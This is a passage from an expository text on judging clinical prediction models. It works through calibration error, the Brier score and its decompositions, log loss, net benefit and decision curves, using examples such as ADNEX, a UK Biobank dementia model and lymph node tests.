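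Models that combine several kinds of data may rank patients better without giving more accurate probabilities. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients. A model based on health records alone had an average AUC of 0.681 and an ECE of 1.42%, and one based on chest X-rays alone had an AUC of 0.654 and an ECE of 9.41%. MedFuse, which combines both, raised the AUC to 0.739, but its ECE was 2.08%, slightly worse than the records model's. Giving more weight to the rarer class in training increased MedFuse's ECE to 4.88% and left its AUC almost unchanged at 0.742.

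Lechuga López and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the weighting improved calibration for patients who had the conditions. They base this on a separate ECE for those patients, which averaged 49% for MedFuse before weighting. But a calibrated model would also score badly on this measure, because every patient in the group has the condition, so the observed frequency is 100% and any lower prediction counts as an error. In the clinic, predicting 5% for everyone would have an error of 95% among the ill patients and 5% among the healthy ones, although it is correct on average. Weighting lowers the error among the ill because it raises predicted risks, whether or not they were too low. The ordinary ECE better measures whether the probabilities became more accurate, and it got worse.

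*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,638 experiments on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The models classified retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays. One set compared six methods of using a few labelled images to adapt a model to grade diabetic eye disease. The three best-calibrated methods had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of about 3.5% to 4.8%. PromptSRC was about 72% accurate but had an ECE of about 11.5%, and the worst-calibrated method, ProGrad, had an ECE of about 23%.

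These figures describe the model's confidence in the class it chooses, rather than its probability of an event, and the two can differ in calibration even for a yes/no diagnosis. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of illness and 20 of them are ill, and gives another 100 patients a 90% risk and all of them are ill. The predicted risks are ten percentage points too low in both groups, so the ECE for the risk of illness is 0.10. But the model predicts "healthy" for the first group and "ill" for the second, with 90% confidence each time, and 180 of the 200 predictions (90%) are correct, so the ECE for confidence is 0.

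Sharifdeen and colleagues also tested whether the calibration methods that worked best on one data set worked best on images from elsewhere. Across 30 tests, the correlation between the rankings averaged −0.06, and no correlation was significantly positive. A hospital therefore cannot choose a calibration method for such a model based on results from another hospital's images, and needs to test the candidates on its own images.

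## Computing the Brier score and splitting it into its parts

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and calibration measures depend only on whether its probabilities match observed frequencies. The Brier score depends on both. For N patients with predicted probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, each 1 or 0, it is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The seven patients from the ROC example show the calculation.

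| Predicted probability | Outcome | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 1.36, so the Brier score is 1.36/7 = 0.194. Two patients, the control at 0.7 and the case at 0.3, account for nearly three quarters of it, because squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones.

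Whether 0.194 is good depends on the prevalence, which is 3/7 here. Predicting 3/7 for everyone would score 3/7 × 4/7 = 0.245. The scaled Brier score expresses the model's improvement on that baseline as a fraction:

scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score/[π(1 − π)].

For the seven patients, the scaled Brier score is 1 − 0.194/0.245 = 0.21. A model that is only as good as the prevalence prediction scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. A model that gives every case a probability of 1 and every control a probability of 0 scores 1. Papers also call the scaled Brier score the Brier skill score or the index of prediction accuracy.

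Dividing all seven predictions by ten leaves the AUC at 0.75 but raises the Brier score to 0.380. The prediction for the case at 0.9 falls to 0.09, so its squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.83. The controls' predictions move closer to 0, which reduces their squared errors, but these had much less room to improve. The scaled score falls to −0.55, which means that predicting the prevalence for every patient would be better than using these probabilities.

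### Brier's rain forecasts

The Brier score comes from meteorology. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by choosing the forecast that would score best rather than the one they believed. His example is a set of ten forecasts of rain or no rain.

His formula differs slightly from the modern one. For each forecast, he summed the squared errors for every possible class. With two classes, the error for "no rain" is (1 − p) − (1 − y) = −(p − y), the same size as the error for "rain", so his score is exactly twice today's binary score and runs from 0 to 2. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster without skill could have scored 0.42 at best, by saying 30% every time. One who relied on past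 records and said 20% every time would have scored 0.44. The factor of two cancels in the scaled score, so both versions give 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55.

Some researchers still use the two-class version. *RCProb* (2026), which presents a method for extracting readable rules from groups of decision trees, uses it and notes that its binary scores are double the usual ones. Not every paper states which version it uses, so a score of 0.19 in one paper and 0.10 in another may come from equally good models.

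### Why the true probabilities score best

Suppose a patient's true risk is q and the model predicts p. The patient contributes (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise, so the earlier algebra for constant predictions applies again, with q in place of the prevalence:

expected contribution = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) reflects the chance involved in whether this patient falls ill and does not depend on the prediction. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The expected score is therefore lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability, and a measure with this property is called strictly proper. The same property holds for a set of predictions, because the score for a group is the average over its patients.

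For a patient whose true risk is 20%, predicting 20% has an expected score of 0.16. Predicting 10% or 30% raises it to 0.17, and predicting zero raises it to 0.20. The proof concerns averages, so luck can reverse the order for one patient. If this patient stays healthy, predicting zero scores 0 and predicting 20% scores 0.04. In a small test set, slightly wrong probabilities can likewise score better than the true ones.

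In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the true probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.177. All ten distorted versions scored worse, from 0.179 to 0.442. Eight of the ten kept the patients in the same order, so they had the same AUC as the true probabilities.

The extra penalty for a wrong prediction, (p − q)², is also symmetric. Predicting 30% when the true probability is 20% adds the same penalty as predicting 20% when it is 30%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, cite a 1971 result by Savage that this symmetry is possible only when the extra penalty is proportional to (p − q)². The infinitely many other proper scores have asymmetric penalties.

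A strictly proper score cannot give every no-skill predictor the same score. If everyone's true risk is 5%, it must rate a constant prediction of 5% above one of 0% or 50%, although all three ignore differences between patients. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that the two properties conflict for any score that averages separate contributions from each case. They consider properness more important. An evaluator who uses the Brier score therefore has to state which baseline they are using, whereas every constant prediction has an AUC of 0.5.

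### Absolute error and log loss

It may seem simpler to average the absolute differences between predictions and outcomes without squaring them. For a patient with true risk q, the expected absolute error is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

This is a straight line in p. It slopes upwards when q is below one half, so the best prediction is 0, and downwards when q is above one half, so the best prediction is 1. Exaggerated predictions can therefore have a lower absolute error than accurate probabilities. In the clinic, predicting 5% for everyone gives a mean absolute error of 0.095, while predicting 0% for everyone gives 0.05.

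In Van Calster and colleagues' simulation, six of the ten distorted versions of the true probabilities had a lower absolute error than the true probabilities themselves. The version with the lowest absolute error (0.282, compared with 0.354 for the true probabilities) divided every probability below 50% by ten and pushed the rest nearly to 100%. Its Brier score was 0.232, worse than the score from predicting the prevalence for everyone.

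Log loss is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a prediction of 0.99 for an event that does not happen, where the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. Raising the prediction to 0.999 increases the Brier score to 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, and increases the log loss, which has no maximum, to 6.9.

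The reason for the difference becomes clear when the two scores are built up from decisions. At a threshold t, a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as harmful as a false positive. Suppose an evaluator charges 2(1 − t) for each missed case and 2t for each false positive, which at a 10% threshold is 1.8 and 0.2. A model that gives an ill patient the probability p misses that patient at every threshold above p. The charges over all those thresholds add up to

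∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − p)².

A healthy patient with the same prediction is a false positive at every threshold up to p, and the losses add up to p². These totals are the patients' contributions to the Brier score. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, plot the average loss against the threshold and call the result a Brier curve, because the area under it is the Brier score.

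The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally. Flores and colleagues show that log loss instead weights each threshold t by 1/[t(1 − t)], which is largest near 0 and 1. If the penalty is 1 − t for a missed case and t for a false positive, the ill patient's total penalty under log loss is the integral of 1/t from p to 1, which is −ln p.

This matters most for rare events. If a patient's true risk is 1% and the model predicts 0.1%, the tenfold error raises the expected Brier score by less than 1%, from 0.00990 to 0.00998. It raises the expected log loss by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070. Log loss is more informative if doctors would act on a risk of 0.5%. If their threshold is 10%, they would make the same decision at either risk, so the Brier score's insensitivity to the error is harmless.

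Log loss also depends on the tiny number that software substitutes for a prediction of zero, a substitution the Brier score doesn't need. One patient who falls ill after such a prediction adds 34.5 to the total with the 10⁻¹⁵ that *RCProb* uses, but would add 16.1 with 10⁻⁷.

### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.15 could come from a model that ranks patients well but gives poorly calibrated probabilities, or from one with well-calibrated probabilities that barely differ between patients. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist A. H. Murphy split the score into three terms that distinguish these cases.

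The derivation starts by grouping patients who have exactly the same prediction. Group k contains a share wₖ of the patients, all with the prediction pₖ, and a fraction oₖ of them have the event. The average squared difference within the group is

oₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The algebra is the same as in the proof above, with the observed frequency in place of the true risk. Averaging over the groups gives

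Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² + Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ).

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this two-part version to Sanders, an earlier meteorologist. Murphy's version splits the second part again. The observed frequencies average out to the prevalence, Σ wₖoₖ = π, and so, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out line by line,

Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) = π(1 − π) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − π)².

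Putting the pieces together gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − π)² + π(1 − π),

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Suppose a model predicts 0.1 for 80 patients and 0.7 for another 20, and 12 patients in each group have the event. The observed frequencies are 15% and 60%, and the prevalence is 24%.

- Reliability is 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.15)² + 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.004.
- Resolution is 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.24)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.24)² = 0.0324.
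- Uncertainty is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824.

The Brier score is 0.004 − 0.0324 + 0.1824 = 0.154. Adding up the 100 squared differences directly gives the same answer, 15.4/100.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers an easier way to see what the terms mean. He compares the Brier scores of three sets of predictions for the same patients:

| Predictions | First 80 patients | Other 20 patients | Brier score |
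|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.154 |
| Recalibrated to the observed frequencies | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| The prevalence for everyone | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.1824 |

Reliability is how much recalibration would lower the Brier score, 0.154 − 0.150 = 0.004. Despite the name, a larger value means less reliable probabilities. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated predictions score than predicting the prevalence for every patient, 0.1824 − 0.150 = 0.0324. It is large when the model sorts patients into groups whose event rates differ widely. Uncertainty is the score from predicting the prevalence, 0.1824, and does not depend on the model.

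In this example, better calibration could improve the score by only 0.004. The remaining 0.150 reflects how much patients within each group differ in outcome, so the developers would gain more from finding new predictors than from adjusting the probabilities. They might not succeed, since some of that 0.150 may be due to chance, which no predictor could remove.

Resolution is related to ranking but differs from the AUC. If the model mistakenly gave 0.7 to the first 80 patients and 0.1 to the other 20, the groups and their event rates would not change, so resolution would still be 0.0324. The AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.30. The mistake would increase the reliability term to 0.292 and the Brier score to 0.442.

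The decomposition also gives another formula for the scaled Brier score. Dividing by the uncertainty term and subtracting from 1 leaves

scaled Brier score = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty,

which in the example is (0.0324 − 0.004)/0.1824 = 0.16. A model beats the prevalence prediction only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, a condition that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses to define a useful forecast.

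The scaled score is not quite proper, although Van Calster and colleagues list it as strictly proper. Its denominator uses the prevalence among the test patients, so the outcomes affect both the numerator and the denominator, and the proof that the Brier score is proper does not apply to it. Jolliffe and Stephenson, and Gneiting and Raftery, note that the problem disappears as the number of patients grows. A denominator based on the prevalence in other data avoids it.

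### Why the exact split needs grouped predictions

Murphy's formula assumes that many cases share each predicted probability. This is true of weather forecasts rounded to the nearest 10%, but a model such as ADNEX can give almost every patient a different probability. If every patient's probability is different, each group contains one patient and has an observed frequency of 0 or 1. For the seven patients, the reliability term would then equal the whole Brier score, 0.194, while resolution and uncertainty would both be 0.245 and cancel out. The total would be correct, but the reliability term would not measure calibration.

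Analysts usually respond by sorting the predictions into bins and using each bin's average prediction. Suppose they put the four patients with predictions below 0.5 in one bin and the other three in another. The average predictions are 0.25 and 0.733, and the observed frequencies are 0.25 and 0.667. The three terms are now 0.002, 0.043 and 0.245. Subtracting the second from the sum of the other two gives 0.204, which is 0.010 more than the actual Brier score.

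The difference arises because 0.204 is the score the model would get if every patient received the average prediction for their bin. Averaging discards useful information. In the lower bin, for example, the one case has a prediction of 0.3, above the average of 0.25.

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that two more terms make the parts sum to the Brier score. The first is the variance of the predictions within bins, which adds 0.0138 for the seven patients. The second is twice the covariance between predictions and outcomes within bins, which subtracts 0.0238. Together they lower the total by 0.010, the amount by which the original three terms exceeded the Brier score. In 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than usual, the original three terms overstated the Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25% when there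 were few bins.

Stephenson and colleagues add the extra terms to resolution. Siegert avoids these terms by calculating score differences from the original predictions instead of bin averages. The analyst recalibrates the predictions by any sensible method, such as logistic regression, and takes the difference between the Brier scores before and after recalibration. The result depends on the recalibration method instead of the bins, so a report should state the method.

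### What happened when ADNEX was recalibrated

Van Calster and colleagues' recalibration of ADNEX on the 894 women awaiting surgery provides the two scores that Siegert's method needs.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.469 | 0.526 |
| Log loss, summed over the women | 370 | 337 |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
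| Specificity at 10% | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy at 10% | 79.4% | 69.1% |

(The preprint prints the second log loss as 377, but that lies outside its own confidence interval, and the log-likelihood of −337 in the same table gives the right figure.)

Reliability is 0.133 − 0.118 = 0.015. Predicting the prevalence for every one of these women scores 0.250, so resolution is 0.250 − 0.118 = 0.132. Only about a ninth of ADNEX's Brier score came from errors that this recalibration could correct. That share might be slightly different for new patients, because the recalibration was fitted and scored on the same women.

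All the strictly proper measures improved and the AUC stayed the same, but accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points.

1. The correction raised the predicted risks. The calibration intercept alone would turn a prediction of about 5% into one of 10%, and the adjustment to the slope changes that figure slightly.
2. The threshold stayed at 10%. Women whose original predictions lay between roughly 5% and 10% therefore moved from the low-risk group to the high-risk group. There were 118 of them.
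3. These women were the 13 extra true positives and 105 extra false positives mentioned earlier. True negatives fell from 296 to 191, which is why specificity dropped to 191/460, or 41.5%.
4. Accuracy gained 13 correct labels and lost 105. The net loss of 92 out of 894 is 10.3 percentage points.

Among the women who moved, 11% had cancer. The original model had put all of them below the 10% threshold, so the correction moved them, as a group, to the right side of it. But moving any group with a cancer rate below 50% into the high-risk category lowers accuracy, because most of its members do not have cancer.

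## Judging what a Brier score says about a model and its clinical use

A Brier score of 0.05 can be poor or excellent, depending on what proportion of patients are ill. In the clinic, it is slightly worse than the baseline of 0.0475. If half the patients were ill, the same 0.05 would give a scaled Brier score of 0.80, far above the 0.47 that ADNEX reached in women awaiting surgery. Even the scaled score does not show how well the best possible model could have done.

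### What the true risks would score

Nobody knows a real patient's true risk, so Hoessly used simulated patients. Hoessly assigned each patient a true risk, and a random draw with that probability decided whether the event occurred. Hoessly then scored the true risks as predictions and repeated this 5,000 times with samples of 300 and 1,000 patients. The risks came either from simple mathematical distributions or from regression models of osteoporosis and smoking fitted to a US health survey.

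| True risks | Prevalence | Score of predicting the prevalence | Median score of the true risks | Scaled score of the true risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| Concentrated around 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Smoking model | 26.3% | 0.194 | 0.168 | 0.13 |
| Osteoporosis model | 7% | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.17 |

The medians are from Hoessly's preprint, and the last column follows from them. A short calculation explains the pattern. A patient with true risk q contributes q(1 − q) on average when the prediction is q. Averaged over patients, this is

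π(1 − π) − Var(q),

where Var(q) is the variance of the true risks. When the risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the variance is 1/12, so the expected score is 0.250 − 0.083 = 0.167. The best scaled score that any model can expect is therefore Var(q)/[π(1 − π)]. If every patient has the same true risk, this is zero, and no model can beat the prevalence prediction except by luck.

A scaled score of 0.15 would be close to the best possible for the osteoporosis patients, but for patients whose risks are spread evenly, it would be less than half the score from predicting each patient's true risk.

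### Five misconceptions

Hoessly lists five common beliefs about the Brier score, and the simulations contain a counterexample to each.

A Brier score of 0 requires every prediction to be exactly 0% or 100% and to match the outcome. Predicting the true osteoporosis risks gives a score of 0.054, so a score of 0 does not mean that a model is perfect. Hoessly advises treating a score of 0 as a likely sign of an error.

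The model with the lower score is not always the better one. When Hoessly added ten percentage points to every osteoporosis risk, the median score was 0.064, far below the 0.168 for the true smoking risks. Comparing only data sets with the same prevalence doesn't solve the problem. Predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179 when the true risks spread evenly, while flawless predictions scored 0.200 when the risks were concentrated around 50%. (The preprint attributes the 0.200 to a distribution called Beta(5,5), but it belongs to Beta(2,2). The true risks under Beta(5,5) would score about 0.227.)

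Comparing models' Brier scores is much safer when the models are tested on the same patients, although the worse model can still score better by chance in a small sample. The Brier score may also rank models differently than a doctor would. If a patient's true risk is 10%, a prediction of zero has an expected score of 0.100 and a prediction of 25% has an expected score of 0.1125, so the Brier score favors zero. Many doctors would nevertheless consider it worse to rule the disease out.

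A low Brier score does not show that a model is calibrated. With ten percentage points added to each, the osteoporosis predictions still score only 0.064, yet they forecast more than twice as many cases as occur. For evenly spread risks, Hoessly compared two changes to the predictions. The first added ten points to every prediction, and the second added ten to a random half and subtracted ten from the rest. Both scored 0.176, although the average prediction was 9.5 points too high after the first change and correct after the second.

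A model with a Brier score near the baseline may still be useful. In samples of 300 patients, predicting each patient's true osteoporosis risk lowered the Brier score by a median of only 0.010 compared with predicting the prevalence for everyone, and the gain was 0.001 or less in 2.5% of samples.

Nor does a score above the baseline prove that the predictions are bad. In samples of 300, the true risks scored worse than the observed prevalence in 6.0% of runs when the risks lay between 0 and 20%, in 3.0% when they lay between 30% and 70%, and in 1.9% for osteoporosis. (The table in the preprint has the inequality the wrong way round, as does a figure caption in the journal version. Read literally, they would mean that the true risks almost always lose.)

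These accidents become rare in large samples, but Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which a quarter of the studies had 353 patients or fewer. With 300 patients, 95% of the Brier scores for the true osteoporosis risks fell between 0.037 and 0.074, so we could learn little about the quality of an osteoporosis model from a score of 0.05.

### A weak model or a hard outcome?

Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, present a dementia model whose Brier score is close to its baseline. The model uses 38 facts about people when they joined UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers aged 40 to 69. The researchers tested it on 50,041 participants held out from the start. Over 15 to 20 years, 1,138 of them (2.27%) were diagnosed with dementia.

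For dementia, the model's Brier score was 0.021, compared with 0.022 for predicting the prevalence for everyone. For Alzheimer's disease alone, which 1.03% developed, both scores round to 0.010. The difference is clearer in the scaled scores, which were 0.068 for dementia (95% confidence interval 0.060 to 0.077) and 0.035 for Alzheimer's disease (0.027 to 0.043). The AUC was slightly higher for Alzheimer's disease (0.863) than for dementia (0.853), so the model ranked people slightly better for the outcome with the lower scaled score.

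The predictions were well calibrated, with an average predicted risk of 2.27% and a calibration slope of 1.02. For a calibrated model, the scaled Brier score equals the average prediction among people who had the event minus the average among those who did not. A score of 0.068 therefore means people who developed dementia had an average predicted risk of about 9%, compared with about 2% for everyone else.

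The ten-year results are similar. The tenth of participants with the highest scores included about 55% of those who developed dementia within ten years, and the half with the lowest scores included about 6%. But even in the top tenth, only 4.6% developed dementia in that time. Squared error stays close to the baseline when nearly everyone at the highest risk does not develop the disease.

Nobody can observe how much the true risks vary, so we can't tell directly whether the model is weak or the outcome is hard to predict. Poor calibration doesn't explain the result, because correcting it would change almost nothing. Comparisons on the same people are more informative. The best of five earlier dementia scores had an AUC of 0.841, and age alone reached 0.799. Adding predictors beyond the 21 most important raised the AUC by at most 0.007. Together, these results suggest that the information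 collected at the first visit can't improve the predictions much further.

These results don't rule out a better model. Kavaklı and Tek did not tune their algorithm's settings. They also replaced missing values with random draws so that the model could not learn from which measurements were missing, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened real signals. The earlier score that came closest improved to 0.847 when it could use the missing values. The outcome is also imperfect, because 4,880 people who died without a dementia diagnosis counted as unaffected.

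The most useful test would add new information, such as brain scans or repeated assessments, and score the old and new models on the same people. A large improvement would show that dementia was more predictable than the first model suggested. If the score didn't improve, that would be weaker evidence that dementia can't be predicted better, because some other measurement might still help.

### Net benefit

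None of this establishes whether doctors should use the model. For that they need a threshold and a comparison with what they would do without a model. Net benefit provides both. With TP true positives and FP false positives among N patients, it is

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 10%, the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/9. A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding 3 ill patients in every 100 with no false positives.

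There are two default strategies. Treating no one produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is 0. Treating everyone has a net benefit of

π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t) = (π − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if the prevalence exceeds the threshold. A model is useful at a given threshold if its net benefit is higher than both. A decision curve plots the model and the two defaults over a range of thresholds, so that doctors with different views of the harms can each find their own.

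The ADNEX results show why a model should be compared with both treating everyone and treating no one. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.443 among women awaiting surgery and 0.041 in the UK hospitals. Treating everyone would have scored 0.428 in the first group and −0.028 in the second, where treating no one was the better default, with a net benefit of 0. ADNEX therefore improved on the better default by 0.014 in the surgical group (0.4427 − 0.4283, before rounding) and by 0.041 in the UK hospitals. Nearly half of the surgical patients had cancer, so a doctor with a 10% threshold would lose little by treating them all instead of using ADNEX.

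Relative utility expresses a model's gain as a fraction of the gain from knowing patients' outcomes in advance. As with the Brier score, perfect probabilities may bring no improvement. *Interpreting relative utility for probabilistic predictions* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of five patients who each have a true risk of 20%. A doctor with a 10% threshold would treat all five without a model, and would do the same with a model that correctly predicts 20% for each. Someone who knew the outcomes would treat only the one who falls ill. The model adds no gain, so its relative utility is 0.

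The dementia score, by contrast, has a scaled Brier score close to zero but may still be useful. Suppose doctors offered a preventive programme to the tenth of participants with the highest predicted risk. If the programme were harmless enough to justify a treatment threshold of 2% risk over ten years, the net benefit would be about 0.003, compared with 0 for treating no one and −0.012 for treating everyone. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit would be slightly below zero, because only 4.6% of the people treated would have developed dementia.

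### The case against choosing tests by Brier score

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue that the score can lead doctors to the wrong test. In their example, 20% of patients having cancer surgery have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, while leaving cancerous ones in place leads to a recurrence. They compare two tests for spread, one specific and one sensitive.

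| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 50% |
| Brier score, results scored as 0 or 1 | 0.140 | 0.410 |
| Brier score, results scored as post-test probabilities | 0.117 | 0.139 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 5% | 0.098 | 0.169 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 10% | 0.096 | 0.146 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 20% | 0.090 | 0.090 |

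The specific test misses half of the 20% of patients with spread and wrongly flags 5% of the 80% without it. With results scored as 0 or 1, its Brier score is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. The sensitive test makes far more errors, but nearly all are false positives, which matter less here than missed spread. Its net benefit is higher at thresholds of 5% and 10%. At 10%, the specific test is even worse than removing everyone's nodes, which has a net benefit of 0.111.

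Treating a positive result as a probability of 100% is open to objection, so Assel and colleagues also scored each result as the share of patients with that result who had spread. These probabilities are calibrated by construction. The gap between the tests narrows, but the specific test still has the better Brier score.

The post-test probabilities also explain the disagreement. After the specific test, the risk is 71% if the result is positive and 12% if it is negative. A surgeon with a 10% threshold would remove the nodes in either case, so the test would not change the decision. After the sensitive test, the risks are 32% and 2%, so the same surgeon would remove the nodes only if the result is positive. If surgeons act on these probabilities, the sensitive test leads to better decisions at thresholds from about 2% to 20%, and the specific test at thresholds from 20% to 71%. The Brier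 score averages the loss over all thresholds, most of which are irrelevant to this operation.

Assel and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with miscalibrated models. At the same prevalence of 20%, a model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154). At a threshold of 10%, however, the overestimating model had the higher net benefit (0.116 against 0.099) because it missed fewer patients who needed treatment. When a disease is common and treatment is harmful, the more sensitive test can have the better Brier score but the lower net benefit. At a prevalence of 70% and a threshold of 80%, the more sensitive of two tests had a Brier score of 0.109, against 0.121 for the other, and a net benefit of 0.39, against 0.44.

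The comparison between treating everyone and treating no one is less convincing. It gives treating everyone a Brier score of 0.80 and treating no one a score of 0.20, although treating everyone is the better policy in the example. These scores treat the two policies as predictions of 100% and 0%. A surgeon who treats everyone may believe that each patient's risk is 20%, and that prediction would score 0.16.

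Still, researchers use the score in the way Assel and colleagues criticise. Assel and colleagues describe a study of Zika infection that compared a new prediction model with several yes/no rules. The study's researchers reported that the model had the lowest Brier score, 0.096, and concluded that it would be useful in countries with epidemics. Among the rules, one with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity had a much better Brier score than one with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity.

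### Averaging only over relevant thresholds

Flores and colleagues accept that the Brier score covers too many thresholds, but they would rather narrow the range than abandon the score. Their argument starts from a link between the two measures. Let L(t) be the average loss at threshold t, with the charges used earlier to build up the Brier score: 2(1 − t) for a missed case and 2t for a false positive. Then

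net benefit = π − L(t)/[2(1 − t)].

At any single threshold, the model with the lower loss has the higher net benefit. Rankings by loss and by net benefit can differ only after averaging over thresholds.

Flores and colleagues therefore average the loss over a range from a to b that doctors consider plausible. The calculation is simple. Raise any prediction below a to a, lower any prediction above b to b, and compute the Brier score. Do the same with the outcomes in place of the predictions, subtract the second result from the first, and divide by b − a. (The charges that they state are half as large, which would halve the result without changing any ranking.)

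For the two lymph node tests, with post-test probabilities and a range of 5% to 20%, this bounded score is 0.160 for the specific test and 0.118 for the sensitive one. Lower scores are better, so the sensitive test now ranks first, as it does by net benefit. When Flores and colleagues reproduced all the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, the rankings by bounded score closely followed those by net benefit at 5%.

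Flores and colleagues also give an example with real data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but recommended risk thresholds vary from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models, one of which they had modified to focus on a threshold of 2%. The modified model had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the others, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each. But over the range from 1.66% to 3%, it had the best bounded score, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662.

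A doctor who needs only a yes or no about tamoxifen should prefer the modified model, but a woman who wants to know her actual risk should not rely on it. The bounded score does not measure how far a prediction lies outside the range, so predictions of 4% and 90% count the same. Net benefit has this limitation at every threshold t, because it depends only on which side of t a prediction falls.

An average of net benefit itself over a wide range of thresholds would depend heavily on the highest ones. The formula above divides the loss by 1 − t, so the same loss lowers net benefit nine times as much at a threshold of 90% as at 10%. Millard and colleagues illustrate this by drawing lines of equal loss on a decision curve.

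Other researchers replace the fixed range with a distribution of thresholds, since patients differ in how they weigh the harms. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, give more weight to the thresholds that more patients would choose. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) applies a similar idea to prescribing statins and proves that parabolic weights give the ordinary Brier score. These methods use more information than a range provides, but Flores and colleagues doubt that doctors can specify the spread of such a distribution, whereas many could name the lowest and highest thresholds they would accept.

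If doctors have agreed on a threshold, net benefit at that threshold measures a model's clinical value directly, and a weighted Brier score adds little. If they have agreed only on a range, a decision curve shows net benefit at every threshold within it, and the bounded score is useful when two models' curves cross and one model must be chosen. The ordinary Brier score is still suitable for judging the probabilities themselves, especially when patients will be told them.

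### The clinic's model again

The clinic's model, with its 40 true positives and 95 false positives, is less accurate than calling everyone healthy. At a threshold of 10%, the comparison looks different:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 95% | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 5% | 0.050 − 0.950/9 = −0.056 |
| Use the model | 89.5% | 0.040 − 0.095/9 = 0.029 |
| Use the version with 50% sensitivity and 92% specificity | 89.9% | 0.025 − 0.076/9 = 0.017 |

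Using the model provides the same benefit as finding 29 ill patients per 1,000 with no false positives. The altered version, which is more accurate but misses 15 more ill patients, loses more than 40% of that benefit.

The model's Brier score depends on how the clinic converts its results into probabilities. Treating each result as a prediction of 0 or 1 gives a score of 0.105, about twice the 0.05 from predicting zero for everyone. But 29.6% of the patients whom the model flags are ill, as are 1.2% of those it clears. Using these two figures as the predictions gives a score of 0.038, lower than the 0.0475 from predicting the 5% prevalence for everyone.

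The model is useful only for treatment thresholds between the same two figures. Below 1.2%, treating everyone is better, because even the patients the model clears are at high enough risk to treat. Above 29.6%, treating no one is better, because even the patients it flags are at too low a risk to treat. Accuracy corresponds to a threshold of 50%, well outside this range.

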